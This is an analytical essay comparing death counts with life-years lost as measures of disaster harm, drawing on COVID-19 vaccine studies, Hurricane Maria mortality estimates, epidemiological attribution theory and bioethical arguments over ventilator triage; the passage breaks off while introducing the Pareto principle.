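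The relation between the two counts can also change within months. DuGoff, Fenelon and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of COVID-19 on Years of Life Lost*, tracked American deaths through obituaries. In April 2020, deaths were 14% above the historical average and life-years lost were 10% above it. In August, deaths were 15% above average, but life-years lost were 17% above because more young adults were dying.

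None of these totals includes the harm to people who survived. *The COVID-19 pandemic and health-related quality of life* compares that harm with the deaths a year into the pandemic, extrapolating from average differences in people's quality of life to whole populations. The median country lost 5 to 11 times as many QALYs to poorer health among the living as to COVID-19 deaths. The US lost an estimated 18.9 million QALYs to poorer health and 1.7 to 3.5 million to deaths.

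The calculation assumes a loss of 3.2 to 6.5 QALYs per death. With the 8.9 QALYs from the American simulation, the US ratio would still be about 4. However, the loss among the living is only about 0.06 QALYs per American, so a small error in measuring average health would change the total a lot. The result is weak evidence for any particular ratio, but it suggests that the choice between deaths and life-years may matter less than whether to count the survivors.

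### The years that vaccines saved

Estimates of what vaccines achieved raise the same problem in reverse. Ioannidis and colleagues, whose study appeared in *JAMA Health Forum* in July 2025, estimated that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 2.5 million deaths worldwide up to October 2024. They put the gain at 14.8 million life-years, or about 6 per death prevented. For each age group, they calculated:

lives saved = N × PI × IFR × VE

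life-years saved = lives saved × LE × *f*

N is the number of people in the group, PI is the share who would have caught the virus without vaccination, IFR is the share of infected people who die, and VE is the share of those deaths that vaccination prevents. LE is the group's remaining life expectancy. The last factor, *f*, adjusts for the victims' health. It would be 1 for a nuclear bomb, which kills people regardless of their health, and 0 for a condition that appears only when someone is already dying.

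Ioannidis and colleagues set *f* at 0.5 for every group, so their figure of 6 years depends largely on that assumption. They support this choice with another study, in which doubling the victims' death rates lowered their average life expectancy from about 10–12 years to 6–8. If *f* were 1, the same deaths would represent 29.5 million life-years, or 11.6 each, close to the American simulation's result. With the Dutch reduction of 28%, *f* would be 0.72 and the gain 8.4 years per death. The Dutch estimate seems a better guide than 0.5, at least for rich countries, because it is based on individual records.

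In the calculation by Ioannidis and colleagues, care-home residents make up 12% of the people saved but only 2% of the life-years saved. The researchers gave residents a life expectancy of two years and then halved it, so each resident saved adds one year to the total.

The number of deaths prevented is even more uncertain than the years per death. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* that vaccines prevented 14.4 million COVID-19 deaths in their first year, or 19.8 million deaths when the model was fitted to excess mortality. Ioannidis and colleagues estimated only about 1.1 million for roughly the same period, before the Omicron variant spread. They assumed lower death rates among infected old people and less effective vaccines, and think models like Watson's are unreliable in such complex circumstances.

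Ioannidis and colleagues also left out most of the benefit to people other than the vaccinated person. Watson and colleagues modelled how the virus spreads, so a vaccinated person in their model can also protect others by not infecting them. Jia, Boyer and colleagues (2025), in *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program*, showed that counting only the deaths prevented among vaccinated people gives a lower bound on the total if vaccination does not indirectly harm others. Ioannidis and colleagues reply that the vaccines gave only modest protection against infection, that this protection faded very quickly, and that vaccinated people may have taken more risks.

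Still, their total looks low. They cite a study of 34 European countries and territories that found 1.6 million lives saved by March 2023, and a study of Latin America and the Caribbean that found 1.18 million deaths prevented by May 2022. Together, these two figures exceed their estimate for the whole world. Watson's figure may be too high, because it rests on the assumption that people would have behaved the same way without vaccines, when they might have been more careful.

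Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues (2026), in *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year*, combined Watson's model with national life expectancies and estimated that vaccines gained 353 million life-years in the first year. That is 24 times the estimate by Ioannidis and colleagues, which covers about four years. It assumes nearly 8 times as many deaths prevented and about 3 times as many years gained per death prevented, roughly 18 against 6. Part of the difference in years per death arises because Benjamin and colleagues did not reduce life expectancy for existing illnesses.

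In a comparison by Ioannidis and colleagues with vaccines for ten other pathogens, COVID-19 vaccination ranks lower by life-years than by lives saved. By lives saved in 2020–2024, it comes third, after vaccination against measles and hepatitis B. By life-years, it also falls well behind vaccination against HPV, yellow fever, rubella and two bacteria, *H. influenzae* and *S. pneumoniae*. The estimates for the other vaccines come from a different model and are in DALYs, so the exact order is doubtful. But a lower rank by life-years makes sense, since several of these vaccines mainly prevent deaths in childhood.

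### Whom to vaccinate first

Goldstein, Cassidy and Wachter (2021), in *Vaccinating the Oldest Against COVID-19*, showed that giving scarce vaccines to the oldest first did best on both counts in the United States, Germany and South Korea. Many people had expected governments to face a choice between saving the most lives, by starting with the oldest, and saving the most years, by starting with younger people.

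The expected number of years that a vaccine saves is the person's risk of dying without it, multiplied by their remaining life expectancy and by the vaccine's effectiveness. Write *m* for the risk and *e* for the remaining years. If the vaccine works equally well at both ages, vaccinating an old person saves more years than vaccinating a young one when

*m*_old ÷ *m*_young > *e*_young ÷ *e*_old

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio. For Americans aged 25 and 80 it is about 5.9, so the 80-year-old should go first, even by life-years, if their risk of dying is more than 5.9 times as high. For COVID-19 it was hundreds of times as high. The inputs that Ioannidis and colleagues used for unvaccinated people before Omicron show the pattern:

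| Age group | Deaths per 100,000 infections | Remaining life expectancy | Life-years lost per 100,000 infections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20–29 | 2 | 49.9 | 100 |
| 40–49 | 35 | 31.8 | 1,100 |
| 60–69 | 506 | 16.2 | 8,200 |
| 70 and over, living at home | 1,800 | 9.2 | 16,600 |
| 70 and over, in care homes | 12,000 | 2 | 24,000 |

The last column multiplies the two before it. People over 70 living at home have about a fifth of the remaining life expectancy of the first group, but 900 times the risk of death. Care-home residents lose the most years per infection, even though they have only two years left. Halving everyone's remaining years to allow for illness would not change the order of the groups.

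The result applies beyond COVID-19. Under common patterns of mortality, it holds for any disease that multiplies everyone's ordinary risk of death by about the same factor, because that risk rises steeply with age. A danger that mostly threatens young people, such as one linked to risk-taking, would not fit this pattern.

Counting life-years instead of deaths reduces the advantage of vaccinating the oldest people. *Risk factor targeting for vaccine prioritization during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a simulation of vaccinating different age groups outside care homes. Over six months, vaccinating 1,000 people aged 80 and over prevented 2.4 deaths and 15.5 disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs). Vaccinating 1,000 people in their sixties prevented 0.5 deaths and 10.6 DALYs. Vaccinating the older group therefore prevented more than four times as many deaths, but only about one and a half times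 as many DALYs. If the older group had been much more difficult or costly to vaccinate, the choice of unit could have determined which group to prioritize.

Developing the vaccines was also an extremely good investment by either unit. Benjamin and colleagues estimated a return of $809 for each dollar spent when they valued every death prevented at a country's value of a statistical life (VSL), and less than half that, $352, when they valued life-years instead.

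The agreement on whom to vaccinate first has limits, because the calculation above covers only the protection that vaccinated people get themselves. If a vaccine also stops them from spreading the virus, vaccinating younger people with many contacts could save more lives overall, including those of old people. *Models of COVID-19 vaccine prioritisation*, a review, found three studies of how best to minimise life-years lost within a country, two of which recommended starting with older people.

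The age pattern of deaths also varied between countries. *Optimal vaccination age varies across countries* (Pifarré i Arolas, Acosta and Myrskylä, 2021) repeated the comparison with confirmed COVID-19 deaths in 40 countries. In 28 of them, vaccinating the oldest group saved the most life-years. In the other 12, the risk of death did not rise steeply enough with age for this to be true. Vaccinating people aged about 90 in Chile and about 70 in Peru saved the most life-years. In Peru, giving the first doses to the very oldest people would have saved more lives per dose but fewer life-years.

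## Can either count be established after a disaster?

Officials can count the deaths that doctors certify as caused by a disaster, or statisticians can estimate excess deaths from all causes, and the two results can differ widely. After Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017, the official toll stood at 64 for months. George Washington University's *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico*, which the island's government commissioned, estimated 2,975 excess deaths. Any calculation of life-years lost has to start from one of these death counts, so an error that large carries over into the life-years figure.

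### The death tolls for Hurricane Maria

The official toll was low mainly because it included only deaths that the storm caused directly, through floods, flying debris or collapsing buildings. *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore, Marqués and colleagues, 2018) explains that federal guidelines also cover people who die because a hurricane cuts them off from medical care. But a doctor has to note the connection on the death certificate. Most doctors on the island had no formal training in filling out certificates, particularly after a disaster. Some told the George Washington researchers that they were reluctant to blame the hurricane because the judgement was subjective and they worried about liability. The island's forensic institute also had to confirm every disaster death, so either the body had to go to San Juan or an examiner had to travel to it.

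Researchers at George Washington University estimated the hurricane's death toll without determining the cause of each death. They fitted a statistical model to monthly deaths from July 2010 to August 2017 and used it to predict how many deaths would have occurred without the hurricane from September 2017 to February 2018. The model predicted 13,633 deaths. The registry recorded 16,608, which is 2,975 more, with a 95% confidence interval of 2,658 to 3,290 for the difference.

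That interval leaves out a large source of doubt, which is how many people were still on the island. The population fell by about 8% in five months as people left, and a smaller population should have fewer deaths. *Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria* (Santos-Burgoa, Sandberg and colleagues, 2018) gives the calculation both ways. Ignoring the departures yields only 1,191 excess deaths out of the same 16,608, with an interval of 836 to 1,544 that does not overlap with the other one. The higher estimate is more credible because the people had left. It could still be somewhat too high if those who left were healthier than others of their age, since their absence would then have prevented fewer deaths than the model assumes.

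Kishore and colleagues estimated deaths after the storm from a household survey instead of relying on death certificates. In early 2018, they asked 3,299 randomly chosen households who had died. Of the 9,522 people in those households, 38 had died between the hurricane and the end of 2017. That is a rate of 14.3 deaths per 1,000 people per year, 62% above the official rate for the same months of 2016, and implies 4,645 excess deaths across the island. Each death in the sample represented about 360 on the island, so a few more or fewer would have changed the estimate substantially. The confidence interval runs from 793 to 8,498. The survey also missed people who had lived alone and died, since nobody was left to answer. A rough correction for this and for household size raised the estimate to 5,740.

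The survey and the registry disagree less than the two headline figures suggest. For September to December, close to the survey's period, George Washington University estimated 2,098 excess deaths, which is well inside the survey's interval.

Journalists from Quartz, Puerto Rico's Center for Investigative Journalism and the Associated Press (2018) tried to identify the people behind the missing deaths. They interviewed about 300 families, reviewed the records of nearly 200 other people and applied the federal criteria. They identified 504 victims, most of whom the storm had killed indirectly. The list is probably far from complete because it depended on relatives coming forward, but others can check each case.

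Cowan, Zavala and colleagues (2025), in *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*, made the simplest comparison. They counted 1,650 more deaths than in the same months a year earlier and did not adjust that figure for the people who had left.

| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government of Puerto Rico | Certified deaths | To December 2017 | 64 |
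| Quartz, CPI and the Associated Press | Named victims | To December 2018 | 504 |
| Santos-Burgoa and colleagues, ignoring departures | Excess deaths | September 2017 to February 2018 | 1,191 |
| Cowan and colleagues | Increase on the year before | 13 September 2017 to 31 March 2018 | 1,650 |
| George Washington University | Excess deaths | September 2017 to February 2018 | 2,975 |
| Kishore and colleagues | Excess deaths, from a survey | 20 September to 31 December 2017 | 4,645 |

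### The victims' ages and the loss of power

The ages of the additional dead are better evidence of who the hurricane killed than the ages of everyone who died. About 77% of all the people who died in the six months after the hurricane were 65 or older, but the share was 76% a year earlier. In Cowan and colleagues' figures, the increase of 1,650 deaths consists of 1,357 more at 65 and over, 348 more among younger adults and 60 fewer among children, plus a few with no recorded age. Older people therefore account for about 82% of the increase. The true share may be lower, because the people in the household survey who left and did not return had a median age of 25, so there were fewer young people on the island to die. *Many old people taking care of old people* cites another estimate, in which 1,038 of 1,205 excess deaths, or 86%, were at age 60 and over.

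These shares are too coarse for a good estimate of life-years. Under IHME's standard life table, a death at 65 counts as about 26 lost years and a death at 80 as about 13, so the loss among the older victims could vary by a factor of two depending on their ages.

Many of them probably died because the electricity failed. Households went without power for an average of 84 of the 102 days between the hurricane and the end of the year. A month after the storm, only 9 of the island's 68 hospitals had power again, according to *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure*, and dialysis centres apparently lacked fuel for their generators. In the survey, 14% of households said they could not get medicines, and nearly 10% reported problems with breathing equipment that needs electricity.

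In the survey, relatives blamed delayed or interrupted medical care for about a third of the 38 deaths after the hurricane, and the storm directly for nearly a tenth. Those shares are only about 13 and 4 people, and nobody could check the relatives' judgement. Blocked roads, dirty water and absent doctors also interrupted care, so the survey cannot isolate the effect of the blackout.

*Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*, a study of Florida nursing homes after Hurricane Irma, comes closer. It found that losing power was associated with roughly 25% higher mortality over the first 7 days and about 10% over 30 days. Those increases equal about 1.8 and 3 days' worth of ordinary deaths, so the number of extra deaths seems to have kept growing after the first week. If the blackout had killed only residents with days to live, the number would have shrunk.

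### Deaths brought forward by weeks or months

Epidemiologists call this kind of shrinkage mortality displacement, or harvesting. It happens when a disaster kills people who were about to die anyway, so that fewer people than usual die in the following weeks or months.

Suppose a heatwave coincides with a blackout and 1,000 people die. Of these, 400 were so ill that they would have died within six months anyway, at an even rate, so they lose an average of three months each. The other 600 would have died at an even rate over the next 20 years, so they lose an average of ten years each. The total loss is 400 × 0.25 + 600 × 10, or 6,100 life-years.

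At first the registry shows 1,000 excess deaths, but the running total then drops:

| Time since the disaster | Excess deaths | Life-years lost by the victims still in the count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First day | 1,000 | 6,100 |
| 3 months | about 790 | about 6,070 |
| 6 months | 585 | about 6,000 |
| 1 year | 570 | about 5,990 |
| 5 years | 450 | about 5,630 |

The death count falls by more than 40% in six months, but the people removed from it account for less than 2% of the life-years lost.

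The life-year count is this stable only if the analyst knows that the 400 were dying. If an ordinary life table gave each of the 1,000 people ten more years, the estimate would be 10,000 life-years instead of 6,100. Real estimates can be wrong by more. *The health effects of hotter summers and heat waves*, a review of British evidence, cites an estimate of 1,914 life-years lost to heat in London each year, which fell by 81%, to 356, after adjustment for short-term displacement.

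The share of heatwave deaths that are merely displaced, meaning they would soon have happened anyway, varies widely. *Clarifying life lost due to cold and heat* cites estimates ranging from 70% of heat deaths in 15 European cities to under 10% in the French heatwave of 2003. In London, later reductions in deaths had cancelled out the initial excess by the eleventh day. The extra risk in Delhi lasted three weeks, which researchers attributed to heat killing children and others who were not close to death. Displacement over months is harder to detect. *Effect of Previous-Winter Mortality on the Association between Summer Temperature and Mortality* notes that researchers have to separate it from the ordinary seasonal rise and fall in deaths.

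In Puerto Rico, the excess grew from 1,271 deaths by the end of October to 2,098 by the end of December and 2,975 by the end of February. People evidently kept dying because of conditions on the island. Some of the early victims may also have had only weeks to live anyway, but an excess count is a net figure, so it cannot be used to tell how many.

### Why the number of hastened deaths can be unknowable

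Better records would not always make it possible to count the deaths. Hammitt, Morfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Premature Deaths, Statistical Lives, and Years of Life Lost*, argue that mortality data alone cannot show how many deaths an exposure brought forward, even if the data come from a randomised trial. The same data can show the total number of life-years lost.

Imagine 1,000 people exposed to some pollutant. Without it, 100 of them would have died at 71, another 100 at 72, and so on up to 80. With it, 100 die at 70, 100 at 71, and so on up to 79. At least two explanations fit:

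- **Many people lose a little.** Everyone dies one year early, so the pollutant hastened 1,000 deaths.
- **A few people lose a lot.** The 100 people who would have died at 80 die at 70 instead, and the pollutant does not affect anyone else. It hastened 100 deaths, by ten years each.

Both cases produce identical death records and the same total loss of 1,000 life-years. Someone counting excess deaths at any point before the group reached 80 would find 100. That count is correct if a few people each lost many years of life, but it is only a tenth of the true number if everyone lost a little.

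Morfeld (2004), in *Years of Life Lost due to exposure*, proves the point about totals by imagining that every exposed person has an unexposed twin who is otherwise identical. The exposed person's loss is the gap between the twins' ages at death. In real data, nobody knows which unexposed person is whose twin. The number of pairs with a gap depends on how people are matched, but the total loss does not, because it is the sum of the ages at death in the unexposed group minus the sum in the exposed group.

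Researchers usually calculate the total by adding up, over all ages:

(observed deaths − expected deaths) × remaining life expectancy

The expected deaths at each age are the number that would occur if the exposed people still alive at that age died at the unexposed group's rate. In the example, 100 more people than expected die at age 70, when unexposed people have an average of 5.5 years left, which makes 550 life-years. Each age from 71 to 79 adds another 50, for a correct total of 1,000. But the 550 for age 70 is wrong under both explanations, because the people who died at 70 lost 100 years in total if everyone lost a little, and 1,000 if a few lost a lot.

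The formula therefore gives a reliable total but not a reliable breakdown by age, and Morfeld shows that a breakdown by cause of death fails too. The lack of a reliable age breakdown is a problem for any method that weights lost years by the victim's age. Even the total is reliable only if the exposure never lengthens anyone's life and the two groups are otherwise alike. After Hurricane Maria, researchers could compare Puerto Rico only with its own earlier years, and its population had shrunk since then.

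The error in the number of deaths could be very large. If an exposure multiplies the death rate by *R*, analysts commonly attribute a share (*R* − 1) ÷ *R* of the deaths to it. In a 2017 letter to a public-health journal, Morfeld and Erren applied a theorem by the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland to a study of air pollution in which *R* was 1.064. The usual formula attributes 6% of deaths to the pollution, but if *R* is the same at every age, the pollution could have hastened anywhere from about 2% to 100% of them.

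The upper extreme is conceivable, since polluted air might weaken everyone's heart and lungs a little. *Analysis of air pollution mortality in terms of life expectancy changes* notes that if pollution brings everybody's death forward, even by an undetectable amount, every death is attributable to it. The air-pollution researchers replied that their method did estimate the deaths that pollution caused. The example of the 1,000 people shows why this claim cannot be right in general.

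The result does not apply to an explosion, where the injuries identify the victims without a comparison group. *The brave new world of lives sacrificed and saved* distinguishes immediate external causes, such as accidents, from factors that merely contribute to chronic disease. Long disruptions can cause deaths of both kinds. An examiner can identify someone killed by a collapsing wall in the hurricane, but there may be no way to tell whether the hurricane caused the death of someone with heart failure who died in November after weeks without power or medicine.

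This ignorance often doesn't matter to a regulator weighing the cost of a safety rule. Hammitt and colleagues show that the average change in risk is enough to value the rule, as long as nobody can tell in advance whose risk will change more or less.

### Cancers that appear decades later

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months, most of them through acute radiation sickness. In 2005, a group of United Nations agencies used a model of how risk rises with dose to forecast that radiation would eventually kill up to about 4,000 of the roughly 600,000 most exposed people. About a quarter of such a population, some 150,000 people, would die of cancer anyway, so the forecast amounts to an increase of less than 3%. A doctor cannot tell a cancer caused by radiation from any other, and an increase that small is very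 hard to detect in a registry.

Delayed deaths also affect the two units differently. In IHME's table, someone killed by a blast at 25 loses about 64 years, while the same person dying at 65 of a cancer that the radiation caused loses about 26. Either outcome adds one death to a death count, provided that officials keep the count open for 40 years. If they close it after one year, they miss the cancer death.

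### What a court or regulator could check

A list of named victims is the easiest count to verify, because each entry has a death certificate and a cause that an opponent can dispute. Adding the victims' ages takes little more work. Registry offices in Puerto Rico lost power after the hurricane and took an average of 17 days to register a death instead of 12, yet fewer than 0.1% of the records lacked age or sex. Medical information deteriorated more, with the share of certificates that gave an uninformative main cause of death, such as dizziness, rising from 20.1% to 23.6%. Officials could therefore have estimated life-years from ages and a standard life table, but an adjustment for the victims' illnesses would have been much less reliable.

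Many disaster zones have much worse records than Puerto Rico. Without a working registry, investigators may have to rely on a survey, and a survey that finds 38 deaths can support a rough total but not a reliable age distribution. Counting life-years may also require a life table that the country has never compiled, though investigators can use a standard one instead.

Most of the disagreement over Maria's death toll would not have mattered for a threshold of more than 50 casualties, like the one in California's law, because all the counts exceed 50. The official count, however, was only 64.

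A court deciding whether a defendant caused a particular death needs more than a total. Greenland and Robins pointed out that the law may need the share of cases that an exposure caused, and that the usual fraction can understate it. Suppose an exposure raises the death rate by half. The usual formula attributes a third of the deaths to it, so a judge who requires a better-than-even chance would reject every claim. But according to the Robins–Greenland theorem, the true share could be anywhere from 15% to 100%. For slow harms like this, mortality data can in principle establish the total life-years lost, but not the number of deaths the exposure caused.

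Both counts can be manipulated by choosing which deaths to include. A government can count only deaths caused directly by the disaster, end the count early or withhold its records. Puerto Rico released its death records to the reporters only after CPI sued. President Donald Trump, by contrast, accused Democrats of inflating the toll with unrelated deaths and tweeted that "3000 people did not die", according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal (2018). A sceptic could have tested that accusation case by case with a list of names, but can only examine the model behind an excess-death estimate.

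A count of life-years depends on further choices, such as the discount rate. *The cost of child health inequalities in Aotearoa New Zealand* gives 26,051 life-years lost for one set of child deaths with no discounting and 4,153 at 8%. A regulator can settle these choices by fixing the discount rate and the life table in advance, so that anyone can redo the arithmetic.

The victims' health is harder to deal with. If the company responsible for the blackout in the earlier example proved that 400 of the 1,000 victims were already dying, it could argue for a toll of 600 deaths instead of 1,000, or for 6,100 life-years instead of the 10,000 from an ordinary life table. Either way, the harm would appear about 40% smaller. A regulator could ignore the victims' health, but the official count of life-years lost would then be almost two-thirds too high.

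## Should a death count once, or by the years it takes away?

Most of the argument about this question comes from hospitals, where two patients might need the last ventilator and one would live five more years if saved, the other fifty. Some philosophers and doctors think this difference should not matter, because every life counts the same, while others think it matters a great deal. For measuring how bad a disaster was, the arguments for counting years are stronger, because the case for equal counting is mostly about how to treat people and less about how much they lose. But some objections to counting years still hold, especially when the years are adjusted for health.

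### Everyone loses the rest of their life

In *The Value of Life*, the British philosopher Harris (1985) starts with two patients who need the last place on a kidney dialysis programme. One is a friendless 70-year-old widower, and the other is a 40-year-old mother of three with a husband and a career. Many people would choose the mother without much thought. *The Contested Value of Life* (Holm, 2024) explains that Harris rejects most of the reasons they would give, including her family, her usefulness to society and her moral worth.

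Harris argues that everyone who wants to go on living values the rest of their life equally, though nobody knows how long it will be. A 17-year-old and a 70-year-old each lose all of it when they die, so deliberately letting either of them die against their will is the same injustice. Harris accepts that some people have a much richer life ahead of them than others, but denies that this makes them more worth saving. In 1985 he allowed an exception for people who had not yet had a reasonable span of life, the "fair innings" view, but he later dropped it.

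Harris (2020), in *Combatting Covid-19*, restated the argument in reply to a plan to distribute vaccines by the life-years each dose would save. He added a comparison with murder, which he thinks is equally wrong whatever the victim's age or health, because a murderer takes everything the victim has and ever will have. He also quoted an English judge, Mars-Jones, who said in 1986 that a gravely ill man's last hours may be the most precious of his life, since he may have business to finish or people to forgive. An outsider does not know such details and so cannot rank what remains of different people's lives. Harris concluded that the only decent course is to count each person as one.

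This is a good reply to a doctor who assumes that the widower's life must be empty, but it is less convincing when the patients differ greatly in how long they could live. Harris writes that there is only one thing wrong with dying, "doing it when you do not want to". If that were the whole harm, everyone who died unwillingly would suffer it equally. But *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, which discusses Harris's view, notes that people value their own lives to different degrees. People also care how much time they have left. A 25-year-old with a week to live would give almost anything to have ten years instead, although in both cases the person has "the rest of a life" to lose.

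### The dispute over ventilators

In March 2020, when hospitals expected to run out of ventilators, *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19* (Emanuel, Persad and colleagues) proposed rules for choosing between patients. The paper described saving more lives and more years of life as "a consensus value across expert reports", but it recommended that doctors first try to maximise the number of patients who survive with a reasonable life expectancy, and consider length of life only when comparing patients with similar chances of survival. It left out quality of life because doctors in an emergency have no time to assess it and it raises ethical and legal problems.

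In *Life-Years & Rationing in the Covid-19 Pandemic* (2021), Gaurke, Prusak and colleagues disputed the consensus. Emanuel and colleagues had cited no expert report that explicitly ranked saving years above other relevant values, and one report they cited did not mention life-years at all. New York's 2015 guidelines considered maximising life-years by excluding older adults, but rejected this as discrimination and used age only to break ties in favour of a child.

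The first finding does not refute the claim, since a report can treat life-years as one value among several without putting them first. New York's rejection is stronger evidence against it. Gaurke and colleagues also found little evidence that the American public agreed. Maryland officials had relied on focus groups of healthy, non-elderly people who chose from a short list of principles. Other surveys had asked about different problems, such as liver transplants, and mostly questioned people outside the United States.

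Transplant rules do not simply rank patients by the years they would gain, although supporters of life-years had also cited these rules as a precedent. The American score for lung transplants combines how long a patient would live without the operation with the chance of surviving the first year after it. The organisation that allocates kidneys considered life expectancy as a criterion and rejected it. It tries to match the expected life of the kidney to that of the patient, so that a kidney likely to work for 15 years does not go to someone likely to die in three.

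*Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?* reports on discussions among members of the public, who strongly preferred to prioritize patients by their chance of survival. They doubted that doctors could predict how long anyone would live, and most agreed that "a life is a life". Other surveys have found more support for considering length of life. These results don't show a consensus or settle which view is right.

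At least 37 American states wrote or revised rationing plans during the pandemic, and many at first included life-years as a criterion. Older and disabled people objected that the plans would deny them ventilators even if they were likely to survive the infection. After the federal Office for Civil Rights intervened, states removed the criterion or reduced it to the chance of surviving five years.

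Gaurke and colleagues make three main arguments against rationing by life-years. First, the virus was already more dangerous for old people, so a hospital that also put them last would harm them twice. Second, dying young is unfortunate but not unfair, so fairness does not require anyone to prefer the young. Third, predictions of survival beyond a year are very inaccurate and open to bias. They would give scarce treatment to the patients most likely to leave hospital alive and use a lottery to break ties.

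The bioethicist John Stone reached a similar conclusion, Medical Xpress (2020) reported. He supported giving priority to patients with a better chance of initial survival, but opposed counting the years they would live afterwards. He also wanted groups that have suffered inequities to have a significant say in the rules. Those groups might worry because average life expectancy differs between populations in American life tables. A hospital that used these averages to maximise life-years would prefer a 25-year-old from the Asian population to one from the American Indian and Alaska Native population.

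However, the alternative that Gaurke and colleagues propose also takes account of time. They would let hospitals exclude patients who are likely to die of another condition within a year, which they call a judgement about whether treatment works. They note that 63% of the patients admitted to an academic medical centre die within five years, so a five-year rule would exclude a huge number of people. That is a good practical reason to prefer a one-year cut-off, but it does not explain why eleven more months of life should count for almost nothing while thirteen months count for as much as fifty years.

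The choice of unit may have mattered less in hospitals than the argument suggests. *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* simulated several sets of rules for allocating ventilators. Those that saved more lives on average also saved more life-years, and rules based on age saved the most of both. The two goals often led to the same policy, as they did with vaccines, where starting with the oldest usually saved the most lives and the most life-years.

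### A longer loss is a worse one

In his 1970 essay "Death", the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that death is bad for the person who dies, even though the dead feel nothing, because it deprives them of the good things their life would otherwise have contained. This view, called the deprivation account, implies that a death that takes fifty good years is worse for its victim than a death that takes one.

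Chappell (2015), in *Against “Saving Lives”*, applies this idea to a hospital that has enough of a rare drug to save either Alice, who would live another twenty years, or both Brian and Cody, who have cancer and would live another five years each. Treating the two men would save one more life but ten fewer life-years. Chappell would treat Alice, because she stands to lose more than Brian and Cody together.

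He argues that this choice shows equal concern for all three, and borrows an example from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. A parent has one dose of a drug and two sick children, one dying and one merely uncomfortable. Flipping a coin would not treat the children as equals, because it would ignore how much more the dying child has to lose. Equal concern means giving the same weight to the same interest, whoever has it. One more year for Brian counts as much as one more year for Alice, but Alice has more years at stake.

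Chappell therefore thinks Harris confuses the worth of a person with the worth of a particular extension of that person's life. Two people can have equal worth even if extending one's life by some amount is worth more than extending the other's by a different amount. This seems right, and it weakens the charge that counting years ranks some people above others.

Sunstein (2004), in *Lives, Life-Years, and Willingness to Pay*, made a similar case for government, soon after a public outcry over a lower official value for the deaths of older Americans. US agencies were then valuing each death prevented at about $6.1 million. A single value per death makes each year an old person loses worth far more than each year a young person loses, and Sunstein argued that this looks more like discrimination than valuing every year equally does. He also pointed out that every old person was once young. A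 rule that protects the young more can therefore benefit everyone at some stage of life, unlike a rule based on race or sex. That is a strong reply to the charge of age discrimination, though people who are already old when the rule begins gain little from it.

The deprivation account has more trouble at the beginning of life. *The badness of death and priorities in health* describes six hypothetical groups of 1,000 people, from 20-week fetuses to 70-year-olds, all of whom would live to 86 if saved. An infant who dies loses 86 years, and a 15-year-old loses 71. On a simple count of years, 1,000 infant deaths are worse than 1,200 deaths at age 15, and 1,000 fetal deaths are worse still.

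Many people would reject at least one of those conclusions. Chappell mentions a way out proposed by the philosopher Jeff McMahan. A newborn has only weak psychological connections to its future self, so it may lose less by dying than an older child would. Chappell does not commit to this view. An analyst who accepted it would have to count a year lost by an infant as less than a full year, and philosophers have not agreed on how much less. The usual formula for life-years lost avoids the problem only by convention, since it excludes deaths before birth and fully counts the years lost to any later death.

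### One month for many, or fifty years for one

In his earlier *Are QALYs Discriminatory?* (2009), Chappell argued that if only the number of people matters, as Harris holds, then postponing the deaths of two 90-year-olds by a month is more important than giving a teenager decades more life. Harris could reply, like the English judge, that the month may be precious. But a month would also be precious to the teenager, who would gain hundreds of them.

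Adding up years also has strange results. By this method, a month of life each for 601 people is better than fifty years for one person, because fifty years is only 600 months. The table shows the result of each count for this case and four others, slightly adapted from Chappell.

| Choice | Lives saved | Life-years saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice for 20 years, or Brian and Cody for 5 years each | 1 or 2 | 20 or 10 |
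| One young adult for 10 years, or nine very old people for 1 year each | 1 or 9 | 10 or 9 |
| Five people for 6 years each, or six people for 5 years each | 5 or 6 | 30 or 30 |
| One person for 50 years, or 601 people for 1 month each | 1 or 601 | 50 or 50.1 |
| One person for 30 years, or a billion people for 1 second each | 1 or 1 billion | 30 or 31.7 |

In the last row, both counts favour the billion people, although nobody can do anything with an extra second. Chappell accepts that this is the wrong answer, and argues that years are not all worth the same to the person who lives them. Raising a family or building a career takes a long time, so five more years can transform a life while a sixth adds less. That would explain why it seems better to give six people five years each than to give five people six. He also grants that someone in sudden danger might benefit greatly from a few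 months to settle their affairs, which is close to what the judge said.

On this view, the number of people saved never matters in itself. Greg Bognar and Samuel Kerstein, whom Chappell criticises, think that common sense values both the number of people and the number of years. Their view would lead to a mixed score, for instance:

score = *k* × people + years

Here *k* is a fixed number of years added for every life, regardless of its length. Alice scores *k* + 20, and Brian and Cody together score 2*k* + 10. The scores are equal when *k* is 10, so anyone who chooses a higher value would save the two men. In the second row of the table, the nine old people score higher if *k* is more than an eighth of a year, or about six and a half weeks. So even a small fixed amount per person can decide a case where the numbers of people differ greatly and the totals of years are close.

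A mixed score would also rank disasters more like a death count does. With *k* at 10, the break-even ratio between deaths at 80 and deaths at 25 falls from 5.9 to 65.0 ÷ 19.4, or about 3.4. But neither common sense nor any survey fixes a value for *k*.

Chappell's own account has a similar problem. He suggests that the years between late adolescence and early retirement usually matter most, but adds that this is an empirical question. If he is right, an exact measure would have to weight those years more heavily, much as the Global Burden of Disease study did before it dropped age weights in 2010, and a plain total of life-years is only a first approximation of how much people have lost.

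### The conflict with the Pareto principle

Economists have a more formal objection to counting all lives equally. It rests on the weak Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone affected prefers one option to another, that option is better. The principle is very hard to reject, because doing so means opposing a choice that everyone involved would make.

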